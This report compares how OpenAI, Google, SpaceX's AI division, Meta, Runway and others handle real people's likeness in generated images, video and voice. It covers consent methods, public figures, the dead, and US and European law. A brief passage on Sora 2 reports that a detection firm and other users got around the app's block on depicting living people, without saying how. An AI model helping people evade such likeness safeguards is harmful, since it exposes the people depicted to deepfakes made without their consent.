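# How AI developers' usage policies treat real people's likeness and identity

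## What counts as a likeness, and which documents set the rules

Companies that build generative AI publish rules on whether their image, video, voice and text models may portray or imitate real people. The rules cover, for example, a photorealistic picture of a politician, a cloned voice, a chatbot that answers as a living novelist, or a nude image made from someone's holiday photograph. Most developers spread these rules over several documents. A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, lists what users may not do. Service terms add contract clauses for particular features. Some developers also publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave. National laws on image, voice and privacy also apply.

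### One photograph, several answers

Suppose an office worker making a farewell card uploads a photograph of a colleague, Daniel, and asks an image model to put him on a snowy mountain summit. Current tools do this in one step. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two models released on 4 November that can both generate and edit pictures, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.6 Flare.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A card that everyone in the office takes as a joke is probably allowed, but posting the same picture online as a real holiday snap probably isn't. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, are stricter about features that accept images or video as input. Section 6 prohibits users of those features from reproducing anyone's likeness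 "without express consent and all necessary rights", whether or not the result could confuse anyone. Unless Daniel has agreed, the joke card therefore breaks the service terms even if it satisfies the usage policies. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since the user can obey both by asking Daniel first. In practice the stricter text decides, so a user who read only the usage policies would get the wrong answer about the card.

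Google's answer also depends on which page you read. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, has no general rule requiring consent to use a likeness. It prohibits impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", intimate imagery made without consent, and content that violates other people's rights. The mountain card seems fine under these rules. But Google's help page on enforcement, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation.

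SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, takes a third approach for its Grok models. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (effective 14 August 2026) prohibits uses that violate a person's privacy or right of publicity, such as sexualised images, deceptive impersonation, defamatory depictions and portrayals in a false light. The card is none of these, so the policy allows it unless some law gives Daniel a claim.

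### Likeness, identity and digital replica

A person's likeness consists of the features by which others can recognise them, such as face, body, voice or manner. OpenAI's usage policies use the word about this broadly, giving photorealistic image and voice as examples. Lawyers have often used it more narrowly. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, by the Oxford researchers Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), traces the term through more than a century of court cases and defines it as a visual depiction that "sufficiently identifies a person" and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person. This definition excludes voices, and the paper cites Midler v. Ford, a 1988 case in which a US appeals court confined "likeness" to visual images.

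Bette Midler won that case anyway. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Ford and its advertising agency had hired a backup singer to imitate her, and that the court held they had appropriated her identity. Identity is the wider notion and covers anything that points an audience to a particular person, including a name or a signature. In 1992 the same court let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that didn't show her face but did show a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board.

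A digital replica is a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's image or voice, which makes it a much narrower category than likeness or identity. The mountain picture of Daniel is a digital replica. A generated pencil caricature of him uses his likeness but isn't a digital replica, and an invented quotation with his name under it uses only his identity.

The researchers' definition and OpenAI's usage policies both depend on whether viewers could be confused, but about different things. Courts have asked whether viewers would think the person shown is the person suing. Bariach and colleagues describe a suit against the rapper Cardi B by a man who said her album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was hidden; the court left it to the jury to decide whether he was identifiable enough. OpenAI's phrase, "confuse authenticity," concerns whether viewers would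 think the content is genuine. A portrait that is unmistakably Daniel but has "made with AI" printed across it is plainly his likeness, yet it plausibly escapes the policy's prohibition because viewers would know it isn't genuine. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase in the policy, so it's unclear how prominent the label would have to be.

### Four acts that policies run together

Words like "impersonation" and "likeness" cover acts that work differently and endanger different people.

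A model can depict someone from a typed prompt only if it has already learned their face. Bariach and colleagues note that this makes public figures easier to depict, because public datasets contain many labelled pictures of them. A prompt that names a private person will normally produce a stranger's face.

Editing an existing photograph removes that limit because the user supplies the face, so anyone with a photograph online can be depicted. One common technique, inpainting, lets the user mask part of a picture and describe what should fill it, leaving the rest unchanged. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), guidance dated 22 July 2025 and written for an earlier image generator, required explicit consent for edits to pictures of real people but let users generate public figures from text unless those figures had opted out. The current service terms keep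 part of this distinction. Section 6 applies to features that take images or video as input, so, read literally, it does not cover a portrait generated from text alone, and only the looser usage policy applies.

Imitating a voice usually involves a separate product with its own clause. OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice feature, for example, builds synthetic voices from written descriptions. Under section 1(b) of the service terms, customers may not use it to reproduce any person's voice without express consent. They must also disclose that the speech is AI-generated, even when the voice is not a real person's.

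A language model can speak as a real person using only text, without their face or voice, by writing an email in their name or holding a conversation as though it were them. Likeness clauses barely cover this, and developers mostly handle it through their impersonation rules, where the test is usually deception. OpenAI lists impersonation in the same line as fraud, scams and spam. Google and SpaceXSI both make deceit part of the prohibition itself.

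A single video can combine these acts. A clip in which Daniel appears to resign, in his own voice and in words he never spoke, could start as an edited photograph and fall under the image, voice and impersonation clauses together.

### Who is bound by what

The documents differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Layer | Whom it binds | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
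| Law | Users, business customers and developers, depending on the statute | Damages, court orders, fines, in some countries prison |
| Usage policy | Users, including businesses that build on the model | Warnings, restricted access, a closed account |
| Service terms | Users and business customers of a particular feature | The same, plus contractual consequences |
| Model specification | The model, as a target for the developer's training | Retraining, or a revised specification |
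| Product filters | Nobody; they act on requests and outputs | A blocked request or a withheld output |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use Claude through another firm's product. For Prompt-to-Voice, business customers must also require their own users to comply with OpenAI's rules.

A usage policy mostly doesn't bind the company that wrote it. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to some restrictions, and Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Daniel is not a party to any of these contracts. He can report the picture or take legal action, but a usage policy is a promise that users make to the developer, and it would be a stretch to read it as a promise to him.

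OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes the Spec, which describes the model, from the usage policies, which set expectations for people, and from monitoring and enforcement, which belong to the wider product. It also concedes that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Spec is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but only weak evidence of what happens when someone uploads a photograph. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, dated 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation.

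An older version of OpenAI's Model Spec shows why the model can't settle much by itself. The version of 27 October 2025, since superseded, told the model to assume that users had the rights to material they supplied for tasks such as translation or paraphrase, because the terms of use already prohibit violating other people's rights (OpenAI, 2025). The model therefore relied on users to follow the terms honestly. OpenAI left room for extra precautions at the level of the whole system, where filters operate. Google combines automated detection with human review.

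### What the law protects

In the United States the main protection is the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their identity. It is a matter of state law, and not every state recognises it. Rijo, drawing on the Congressional Research Service, counts 35 states that did as of 2020, and 25 with statutes. California's section 3344 bars knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or products without consent, and sets minimum damages of $750. New York passed its statute in 1903, the year after the state's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters advertising flour. Because the right protects the commercial value of being recognisable, it generally doesn't cover something like a farewell card that is neither sold nor used in advertising.

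European personality rights protect a person's control over their own image, whether or not anyone makes money from it. They vary by country because the EU has not harmonised them. *Deepfakes and the law*, a July 2026 survey by the law firm DLA Piper, covers three countries. Germany requires consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a recognisable image of a person, including an AI-generated one. Italy requires consent to reproduce an image as well as to disseminate it. In Spain, manipulating someone's image can be unlawful even if nobody publishes the result. Daniel's position is therefore stronger in Madrid than in Los Angeles. It is weaker still in London, because Britain does not formally recognise personality rights and claimants must use other remedies, such as an action for passing off.

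Company rules can be broader than these laws because developers act earlier, when a picture is made. Most of the laws apply when someone publishes or sells it. Bariach and colleagues argue that most of the harm also arises then, since the person who generated the image knows that it is fake. But a developer cannot track a file once the user downloads it, so it has reason to restrict what users generate. Section 6 of OpenAI's service terms, for example, covers a private card that American publicity law would not. Company rules can also be narrower than the law. German law has no exception for fakes that deceive nobody, so a clearly labelled picture of Daniel could satisfy OpenAI's usage policy and still be unlawful to post in Berlin. OpenAI tells users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". SpaceXSI's clause depends partly on local law, because it refers to privacy and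 publicity rights, which vary by jurisdiction.

### Which developers, and how to compare them

For images and video, the comparison covers OpenAI, Google, SpaceX's AI division, Meta, Midjourney and Runway. The first three offer image generation alongside general-purpose chatbots. Meta also runs social networks where such pictures circulate, while Midjourney built its business on image generation and Runway on video generation. For voice, the comparison covers OpenAI, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, a specialist in synthetic speech. For text, it covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, some of them modelled on real people.

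A fair comparison needs the current official text, with its effective date, and should compare clauses from the same level of policy. OpenAI's service terms look stricter than Google's general policy, but the two companies' general policies look much closer in strictness. The lack of a specific clause also doesn't mean a use is allowed, since Google's ban on violating others' rights could cover many uses its policy doesn't list.

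A policy's date is a limited guide to how current its likeness rules are. Google's policy is almost two years old and OpenAI's is two weeks old, but the changelog for OpenAI's latest revision doesn't mention likeness, only model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security. Even a recently updated document can contain outdated terms. Section 6 of OpenAI's service terms still sets conditions for uploading a "cameo" to Sora, its video app, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

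## Consent and how it is proved

A rule that requires consent leaves open when a user needs it, whose word counts as proof, and whether the person depicted can later withdraw it. A company can be strict on one of these points and lax on the others. Runway's *Usage Policy*, last updated on 6 March 2026, prohibits any use of another person's image, video or audio without permission, but it doesn't specify how users should prove they have it.

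Proving consent is the hardest part. If a colleague says over lunch that putting him on a card is a great idea, he has consented by any ordinary standard, but no image model can check that, so developers use substitutes. The strictest is to block every uploaded face. Verified opt-in is looser and requires the people depicted to record themselves. Under consent attestation, the user states that everyone shown has agreed. Under opt-out, the company assumes agreement until somebody objects. The loosest method is to wait for complaints about pictures that already exist. Many products combine several of these methods.

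### Blocking every uploaded face

Blocking uploads of faces avoids the need to prove consent. An automated check searches each uploaded picture for a human face, and the system rejects the file if it finds one, regardless of who the person is or what they have agreed to. OpenAI took a similar approach when it launched its video model Sora 2 in September 2025. According to its *Sora 2 System Card*, the company restricted uploads of images featuring a photorealistic person, along with all video uploads. Outside companies that connected their software to the model through OpenAI's API faced similar limits. Flora, one such company, told customers in *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) that the API was rejecting input images with human faces and would not generate real people.

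An upload ban is a crude method because it stops people from animating their own wedding photographs and misses anyone the model can already draw from a name. Within weeks of the launch, MPR News (2025) reported that people had used Sora to recreate Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams. OpenAI was restricting uploaded faces at the time, so users presumably did this with typed prompts. An upload ban therefore protects Daniel, whose face no model is likely to have learned, much better than a film star. To protect the film star, a developer needs a separate filter on names and finished pictures.

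### Verified opt-in

Google's avatars are a good current example of verified opt-in. According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, the user opens Gemini on a computer, chooses the avatar option and scans a QR code with a phone. The phone then records the user's face and voice as they follow instructions, such as turning their head. The user can then appear in a generated video by typing @ followed by their own Google username. They must be an adult with a personal account and a paid plan, and Google doesn't offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

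The method is strong because the person whose likeness would be used has to take part. A photograph of Daniel shouldn't pass a check that asks him to turn his head, but a good enough live fake might. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* says Google may use the recordings, sometimes with human reviewers, to verify that a real person is consenting to an avatar of themselves. In its video editor Vids, Google restricts each avatar to the account holder's own likeness.

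It protects people only inside the avatar feature, which is its main gap. Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* lets users make a clip from up to five uploaded images. Users must have rights to the images, but the instructions include no identity check for the people in them. A colleague can therefore try to make a video of Daniel from his photograph, without his avatar, though Google's filters may block it.

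Deleting the recordings only partly withdraws a user's consent. Google removes them from its systems and the avatar can't appear in anything new, but videos the user has already published stay up until the user deletes them in each service. YouTube keeps its own avatar and recordings, which the user has to delete separately.

### Consent attestation

Under attestation, the company accepts the user's word. By March 2026, Sora users could upload photographs of other people after attesting that they had consent from everyone featured and the rights to the picture. OpenAI applied stricter filters to videos made from these photographs than to videos of people who had recorded themselves, which seems sensible because attestation is weaker proof of consent. The filters were stricter still for photographs of children or people who looked young. OpenAI also watermarked every video made from these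 uploads that a user shared.

Other versions require less of the user. Luma AI's *Content Policy* lets users upload pictures only of themselves and of people, including celebrities and other public figures, who have given "explicit, informed consent". Under OpenAI's service terms, anyone who shares an image publicly on its services "represents" by doing so that they have all necessary rights. Google tells Gemini users to upload only photos they have the right to use. Users could easily misread that instruction, because having the right to use a photograph is different from having the consent of the people in it. A wedding photographer, for example, may own the copyright in every picture without having spoken to most of the guests.

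Group photographs make the best case for attestation. Suppose Daniel's whole team of twelve is in the picture. Verified opt-in on Google's model would require twelve adults, each with an account in a supported country, to record themselves for a ten-second joke. Family pictures are harder still, because a grandmother may not own a smartphone and a toddler can't give meaningful consent. Verified opt-in also requires everyone to give a company recordings of their face and voice, which Google acknowledges some jurisdictions may treat as biometric data. Someone happy to appear in a birthday video could reasonably refuse. OpenAI gave photos of family and friends as its example when it began allowing these uploads.

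The user who confirms consent is also the person with the most to gain from confirming it. Someone making a humiliating clip of an ex will tick the box, and so will someone who honestly believes their friends won't mind. For the team photograph, the user may have asked three of the twelve people, while the other nine agreed only to be photographed, not to appear in a generated video. OpenAI's description of the method doesn't mention notifying the people shown. Without notice, they can't correct a false statement until they happen to come across the video.

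Attestation gives the company clear grounds for closing an account if it later finds out that the user lied. It is hard to judge whether the box also deters lying, because OpenAI's safety page for Sora gives no figure for false attestations. The method seems defensible for harmless edits backed by strict filters, but nearly worthless against a user who means harm. A developer could strengthen it by having the user send each person a link to confirm consent, at least before posting a video publicly. With a group of twelve, this would be somewhat inconvenient, but far less so than twelve face scans.

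### Opt-out

Meta tried an opt-out approach in July 2026 with its new image generator, Muse Image, which let users put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by tagging the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta didn't notify the people depicted and that those who objected had to turn the setting off themselves. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and other Instagram users to turn it off. The talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" instead.

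Meta launched the feature on 7 July and removed it on 10 July, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* quotes a company statement conceding that the feature had "missed the mark". It describes the feature as an "automatic opt-in", meaning that Meta had opted everyone in without asking, which this report calls an opt-out.

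Meta withdrew only the tagging feature. Quartz (2026) reported that Muse Image remained available through WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and the generator can take photos as input. A user who had saved Daniel's picture from Instagram could presumably still upload it. Removing tagging still made a difference, because the feature had required only a username.

A company that relies on opt-outs can't distinguish people who are content to be depicted from people who don't know they can opt out. OpenAI had this problem when it launched an image generator that could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. In April 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or to be unaware of the choice.

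Enforcing an opt-out is also awkward. A developer can easily block a typed name, but to block a face in uploaded photographs, it needs a reference picture of everyone who has objected and has to compare each upload with all of them. The people most worried about their privacy would then have to give the company pictures of their faces. An account setting is simpler, but it wouldn't necessarily cover pictures of the user on friends' accounts.

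### Complaints after the fact

The last method is a complaint form, which Google offers to people who believe that another user has generated or altered their likeness with its AI tools. The person signs in with a personal Google account, passes a selfie verification and a liveness check, gives their full legal name and country, and uploads one image or video. If Google's automated system determines that Google's AI didn't make the file, the person can't submit the form. Google sends no updates on the investigation. If it upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the other user's account.

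Complainants can't use this form to have the picture taken down; Google directs them to a separate reporting tool for illegal content. The form also doesn't accept audio files or complaints from anyone under 18, and it's available only in regions where Google offers selfie verification. Its larger weakness is that people have to know about a picture before they can complain. If a colleague shares a picture of Daniel in a private group chat, Daniel may never see it.

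The form also puts the heavier burden of proof on the wrong person. Whoever uploaded Daniel's photograph only had to promise that they had rights to it, while Daniel has to prove his identity with a live face scan. Google has a decent reason for the check, since without it people could file complaints in each other's names to get accounts restricted, but it still requires Daniel to give a scan of his face to the company whose product was used against him.

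SpaceXSI has a simpler reporting process. Users can report a picture from a menu inside Grok, and anyone can email the company. Its policy doesn't mention an identity check for either method.

### One cartoon under three OpenAI rules

OpenAI's rules mix these methods, so the same picture can be allowed under one and prohibited under another. For example, a user might want to post a cartoon of a serving government minister asleep at her desk, captioned "AI-generated cartoon". The minister has neither agreed nor objected to it. The user is posting it for fun, so OpenAI's separate ban on political campaigning doesn't apply.

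OpenAI's usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 allow the cartoon because their likeness clause covers only uses that could confuse authenticity, and nobody would take the cartoon for a genuine record of the minister. The previous version, dated 29 October 2025, used the same wording.

Section 6 of the service terms of 13 November 2026 applies only if the user uploads something. If a user uploads a press photograph of a minister and asks for a cartoon version, the section requires the minister's express consent and "all necessary rights", which would probably include the photographer's. It does not cover a cartoon made from a typed description.

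The image rule in OpenAI's July 2025 guidance makes nearly the same distinction, except that the minister could block the typed version by opting out.

| OpenAI text | Cartoon from a typed prompt | Cartoon from an uploaded press photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies, in force 20 November 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Service terms, 13 November 2026 | Outside section 6 | Needs her express consent |
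| Image rule of 2025 | Allowed unless she has opted out | Needs her explicit consent |

A user can comply with all three texts if they are read as separate conditions. Editing a photograph requires consent, generating an image of a public figure from text requires only that there is no objection, and neither kind of picture may pass for genuine. If the texts did conflict, the service terms would override the user's main agreement with OpenAI, which is defined loosely enough that it probably includes the usage policies.

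The combined rule still oddly allows two users to make near-identical cartoons of the minister, one from a typed description and one from a photograph, with only the photograph user in breach, because the minister's silence can't count as the "express consent" that the photograph requires. A user might argue that a caricature doesn't "reproduce" a likeness. The terms don't define that word, so the argument might succeed, but it would also exempt every cartoon of a private person from the consent rule.

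If the minister had opted out, the 2025 rule would forbid the typed version but the usage policies would allow it. That conflict matters only if the opt-out still operates, which is unclear. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by Joanne Jang of OpenAI, described the opt-out list as a way to avoid deciding who counts as important. Neither the current usage policies nor the service terms mention the list. Nor does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of 8 September 2026, which covers the risk of more convincing deepfakes of real people and describes the filters on prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs. A system card needn't list every rule, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped the list. But a politician who wanted to rely on the opt-out today would have to cite guidance from July 2025, written for an older generator. Until OpenAI confirms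 that the opt-out still operates, it's safer to assume that it doesn't and to treat the usage policies as the main rule for the typed cartoon.

### Sora's changing rules

Sora comes closest to a practical trial of these methods, because OpenAI tried several of them on it. When OpenAI opened the first version to the public in December 2024, it let only some users upload images or videos of people, according to a letter from the company published by the office of US senator Jeanne Shaheen.

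The Sora 2 app, released in September 2025, blocked uploaded photographs of people but let users add their own likeness to videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the launch announcement, called this an "upload yourself" feature, and the app called the result a cameo. Users recorded their own face and voice and chose who else could use the cameo. They could see every video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete those videos or revoke access at any time. An optional setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to the person's appearance.

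This is about as much control as any of these companies has offered, but a cameo recorded consent to being available for videos, not to any particular video. If Daniel opened his cameo to the office and a colleague drafted a clip of him weeping on the summit, Daniel could object only once the clip existed. He could then delete it from Sora, but not from the phone of anyone who had saved a copy. The service terms gave other users no right to use a cameo outside OpenAI's services, which is a contractual limit rather than a technical one.

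OpenAI changed the rules several times. In October 2025 it announced new policies after complaints from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies. By 23 March 2026 it had renamed cameos "characters" and was accepting photographs of family and friends on the user's attestation. This weakened the older protection, because someone who had never recorded a character, or had revoked access to one, could now appear in a video if another user vouched for them. OpenAI also took measures to block public figures who hadn't recorded a character. The block presumably depends on recognising the person, so it would do little to protect Daniel.

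OpenAI's description of the protections also became more modest. In *Launching Sora responsibly*, OpenAI said its goal was to put users "in control of your likeness end-to-end" and that every output carried a visible watermark at launch. In the March 2026 text, it said that characters gave "strong control" and that many outputs carried a visible watermark.

The app closed on 26 April 2026, less than five weeks after that text appeared. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September and said it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. Consent doesn't seem to have been the reason. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up computing power, and that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure therefore doesn't show whether attestation or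 cameos worked. OpenAI's safety pages for Sora don't include counts of revoked characters, false attestations or complaints from people in uploaded photographs, which would have made the trial informative.

### Consent clauses at other companies

The table shows how other companies handle images and video. Meta's row is based on the company's public statements about Muse Image, which are weaker evidence than a policy clause because they don't bind users.

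| Company | Text and date | When the user needs consent | Proof | What the person shown can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy, 17 December 2024, with current help pages | When the law requires it for personal data or biometrics, and for intimate imagery; a help page goes further | A face and voice recording for avatars; the user's word for uploads | Delete their own avatar recordings; file a verified complaint |
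| SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) | Acceptable Use Policy, 14 August 2026 | No general rule; users may not violate privacy or publicity rights | None specified | Report the picture in Grok or by email |
| Meta | Statements on Muse Image, July 2026 | No general rule stated; Meta has withdrawn Instagram tagging | None stated | While tagging lasted, opt out |
| Runway | Usage Policy, 6 March 2026 | For any use of another person's image, video or audio | None specified | Report the content to Runway |

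Runway has the strictest wording, and it appears to be stable. ConductAtlas, an archive that checks policies for changes, still found the March date on the policy in the autumn of 2026 (*Runway Usage Policy*, 2026). A user who redrew the minister's press photograph in Runway would clearly need her permission. The rule is less clear for a cartoon made from a typed description, because "use of an image" might cover only the picture a user puts in, not the one that comes out. Runway doesn't require the permission to be express or written, so Daniel's remark over lunch might be enough.

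In its Characters and Game Worlds products, Runway prohibits characters based on the face or voice of anyone under 18, even if a parent consents. This means the company doesn't have to judge whether a parent's consent is genuine, but it also rules out harmless family projects like those OpenAI was trying to allow on Sora.

Google's general policy is much looser because it requires consent only where the law does. It probably allows the minister's labelled cartoon, whichever way the user makes it. The complaint form falls between that policy and the stricter wording of Google's enforcement page. It invites reports of any likeness generated without "explicit consent" but says only that such pictures "may" violate the policy.

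## Public figures, private people and the dead

Most of the consent clauses apply equally to the minister asleep at her desk and to Daniel on his mountain. But a model can often draw the minister from her name alone, while Daniel's name gives a picture of someone else. There is also more reason to let users draw the minister. Cartoonists and reporters have always portrayed powerful people without asking them, and a consent rule would let ministers block satire they dislike. In the autumn of 2025, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, answered a mocking video from President Trump with AI videos of a cartoonishly oafish Vice President JD Vance, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). A rule requiring Vance's consent would probably have prevented them. The argument for allowing satire of the powerful doesn't cover a video of Daniel, whose conduct matters only to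 his family and his office.

Famous people attract more abuse, but they also have more ways to respond to it. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, says hundreds of fake posts about Greenland have misused a fellow politician, Karsten Hønge. Newspapers would print Hønge's denial. Daniel's would reach only the people he tells, and someone who has never met him has little to check a fake against. Private people therefore have the stronger claim to a consent rule, even though they are harder to depict without a photograph.

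### How policies define a public figure

AI developers' usage policies mostly don't distinguish between public figures and private people. OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November 2026 never use the term "public figure", and their likeness clause protects "someone", which can mean anyone. The likeness and impersonation clauses at Google and SpaceXSI also cover both famous and unknown people.

AI policies could borrow a definition of "public figure" from American libel law. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court recognised people so famous that they are public figures for all purposes, and people who become public figures on a single issue by entering a public controversy. Both must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which makes a libel case harder to win. A workable definition for AI policies would cover anyone whose office,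 candidacy, fame or part in a public controversy makes their conduct a matter of legitimate public interest.

OpenAI came closest to a definition of its own in the essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which offered an opt-out to anyone "who can be depicted by our models". Whether someone qualifies depends on the training data rather than on whether they hold public power. A model probably can't draw a county councillor who decides planning applications, but it may draw a teenager well if his school photograph became a meme. Even a prominent candidate can fall outside the definition for a while. CJR reported that Grok and Meta AI both failed to draw Zohran Mamdani accurately while he was running for mayor of New York.

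A person's public status matters indirectly at two other companies. SpaceXSI prohibits defamatory depictions and violations of publicity rights, and American law on both depends partly on how well known the person is. Meta's short-lived tagging feature made any adult with a public Instagram account available for tagging, which would have included Daniel if he had never changed his settings.

### From a block to an opt-out

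OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image models used filters intended to stop any picture of a public figure. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, published on 25 March 2025, lifted this general ban for a new image generator in ChatGPT. Users could generate images of adult public figures from a typed prompt, subject to the safeguards OpenAI already applied to edited photographs of people, including filters against violent, hateful and erotic material. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors. Adult public figures could opt out by filling in a form.

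The old block was easy to explain but crude. It would have applied equally to a teacher who wanted a picture of Angela Merkel for a worksheet and to someone faking her arrest. OpenAI called the new approach "more fine-grained", which seems fair, since filters could now assess what a picture showed as well as who was in it.

OpenAI's later documents are harder to reconcile with the change. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026) warns that greater realism could produce more convincing deepfakes of real people, including political ones, and says that such images violate the usage policies. The card is consistent with those policies if "deepfakes" means pictures that could fool someone. If the word covers any realistic political picture of a real person, OpenAI has withdrawn much of what it allowed in March 2025. The first reading is more plausible, because the usage policies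 contain no ban that broad.

### Joanne Jang's argument

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote the essay to defend the new default. Combined with the reasons in the addendum, her argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI's staff should not decide who is important enough for special protection.
2. Pictures of public figures have educational, historical, satirical and political value.
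3. Anyone the models can depict may opt out.
4. The models should therefore depict adults by default and refuse only those who have opted out.

A company can avoid ranking people by importance either by allowing depictions by default or by blocking everyone, as OpenAI had tried to do with DALL·E. Staff would understandably want to avoid ranking, since they would have to defend every name on the list, but that doesn't favour one rule over the other. OpenAI also gave up less choice than this reasoning implies. Its staff still decided that minors needed stronger protection than adults, and their choice of training data affected whom the model could draw. If the worry is arbitrary judgement, a rule can rely on public facts, such as whether someone holds office or appears on a ballot.

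The argument depends mainly on the value of the pictures, and that premise mostly holds. Jang also makes the good point that companies readily imagine the harm a picture might do but rarely count the jokes and lessons that a ban prevents. But the argument supports allowing recognisable pictures more than realistic ones, since the sleeping minister works well as a cartoon. Some satire needs realism, such as a fake news bulletin that becomes absurd halfway through, but people can easily cut off the second half and share the rest as genuine. Stampe told B.T. that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. A satire label at the end did not reassure her, because viewers could still mistake the figure for her.

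The opt-out is the weakest premise, because not using it is poor evidence that someone doesn't mind being depicted. To opt out, people must know that the generator exists, that it can depict them and that OpenAI offers a form. A senator's press office might know all this, but a retired newsreader probably doesn't. The surest way for her to find out whether the model can depict her is to open an account and type in her name.

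Outsiders also can't tell how many people have used the opt-out. In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. CJR reported that ChatGPT produced about half of them. The others may have opted out, or a filter may have blocked the scene, and only OpenAI could say which.

The opt-out also works against the second premise, that pictures of politicians are valuable because they allow satire. It gives the most protection to the politicians who are most sensitive to mockery. Jang could correctly reply that satirists have other tools, but that reply would answer complaints about the old DALL·E block equally well.

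Her first two premises better fit a rule that allows plainly unreal pictures of public figures, with no veto for the people depicted, and requires consent for pictures that could pass as genuine. The "confuse authenticity" clause in OpenAI's usage policies comes close to this.

### Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.

For video, OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to living people. The Sora 2 app let users depict them only through cameos. Asked about the difference from ChatGPT, OpenAI told CJR that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness and deception. The app followed this rule in the Tow Center's tests, but Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, used more sophisticated methods to get around it within a day of the release.

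Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, discovered that other people were getting round it too. He complained about unauthorised versions of himself to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and in October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union and others in Hollywood. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*, OpenAI promised stronger guardrails against copying the voice or likeness of people who had not opted in. The union's president, Sean Astin, called opt-in "the only way to do business". Sora's rule for the living had been opt-in from the start, so the main change was to the filtering. The episode also shows how much fame helps a person object, since Cranston's complaint led to a public commitment from OpenAI, whereas Daniel could only have used the app's reporting tools.

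The dispute over Martin Luther King Jr. was about a gap in the opt-in rule, which did not cover the dead. Users made realistic videos of King stealing from a grocery store, as well as realistic videos of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. King's daughter Bernice wrote, "Please stop," and Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop making deepfakes of her father.

OpenAI then blocked King's likeness and issued a statement with his estate. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, quotes OpenAI's offer to other families, under which authorised representatives or estate owners "can request that their likeness not be used". This was an opt-out, whereas living people had to agree before they could appear in Sora. OpenAI defended the difference by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures.

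There are decent reasons to treat the dead differently. They can't opt in by recording a cameo, so a strict opt-in rule would have removed Cleopatra and Napoleon along with King. Many historical figures have no estate to ask for permission. American law also protects the dead less. Libel law generally doesn't cover them, and publicity rights survive death only in some states. A fake can still hurt a dead person's family and distort the historical record, but it can't make that person lose a job or embarrass them in a meeting.

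These reasons are strong for Cleopatra and much weaker for Robin Williams, who died in 2014 and whose children can see the clips. OpenAI could have required an estate's permission for realistic videos of people who died within perhaps the past fifty years, and allowed videos of earlier figures without it. The cutoff would be arbitrary, but so are those in copyright law. A more serious problem is that an estate may not act as the family wishes. It might license an advertisement that the children hate. It might also refuse permission for a documentary that criticises their father, so the rule would need exceptions for history and criticism.

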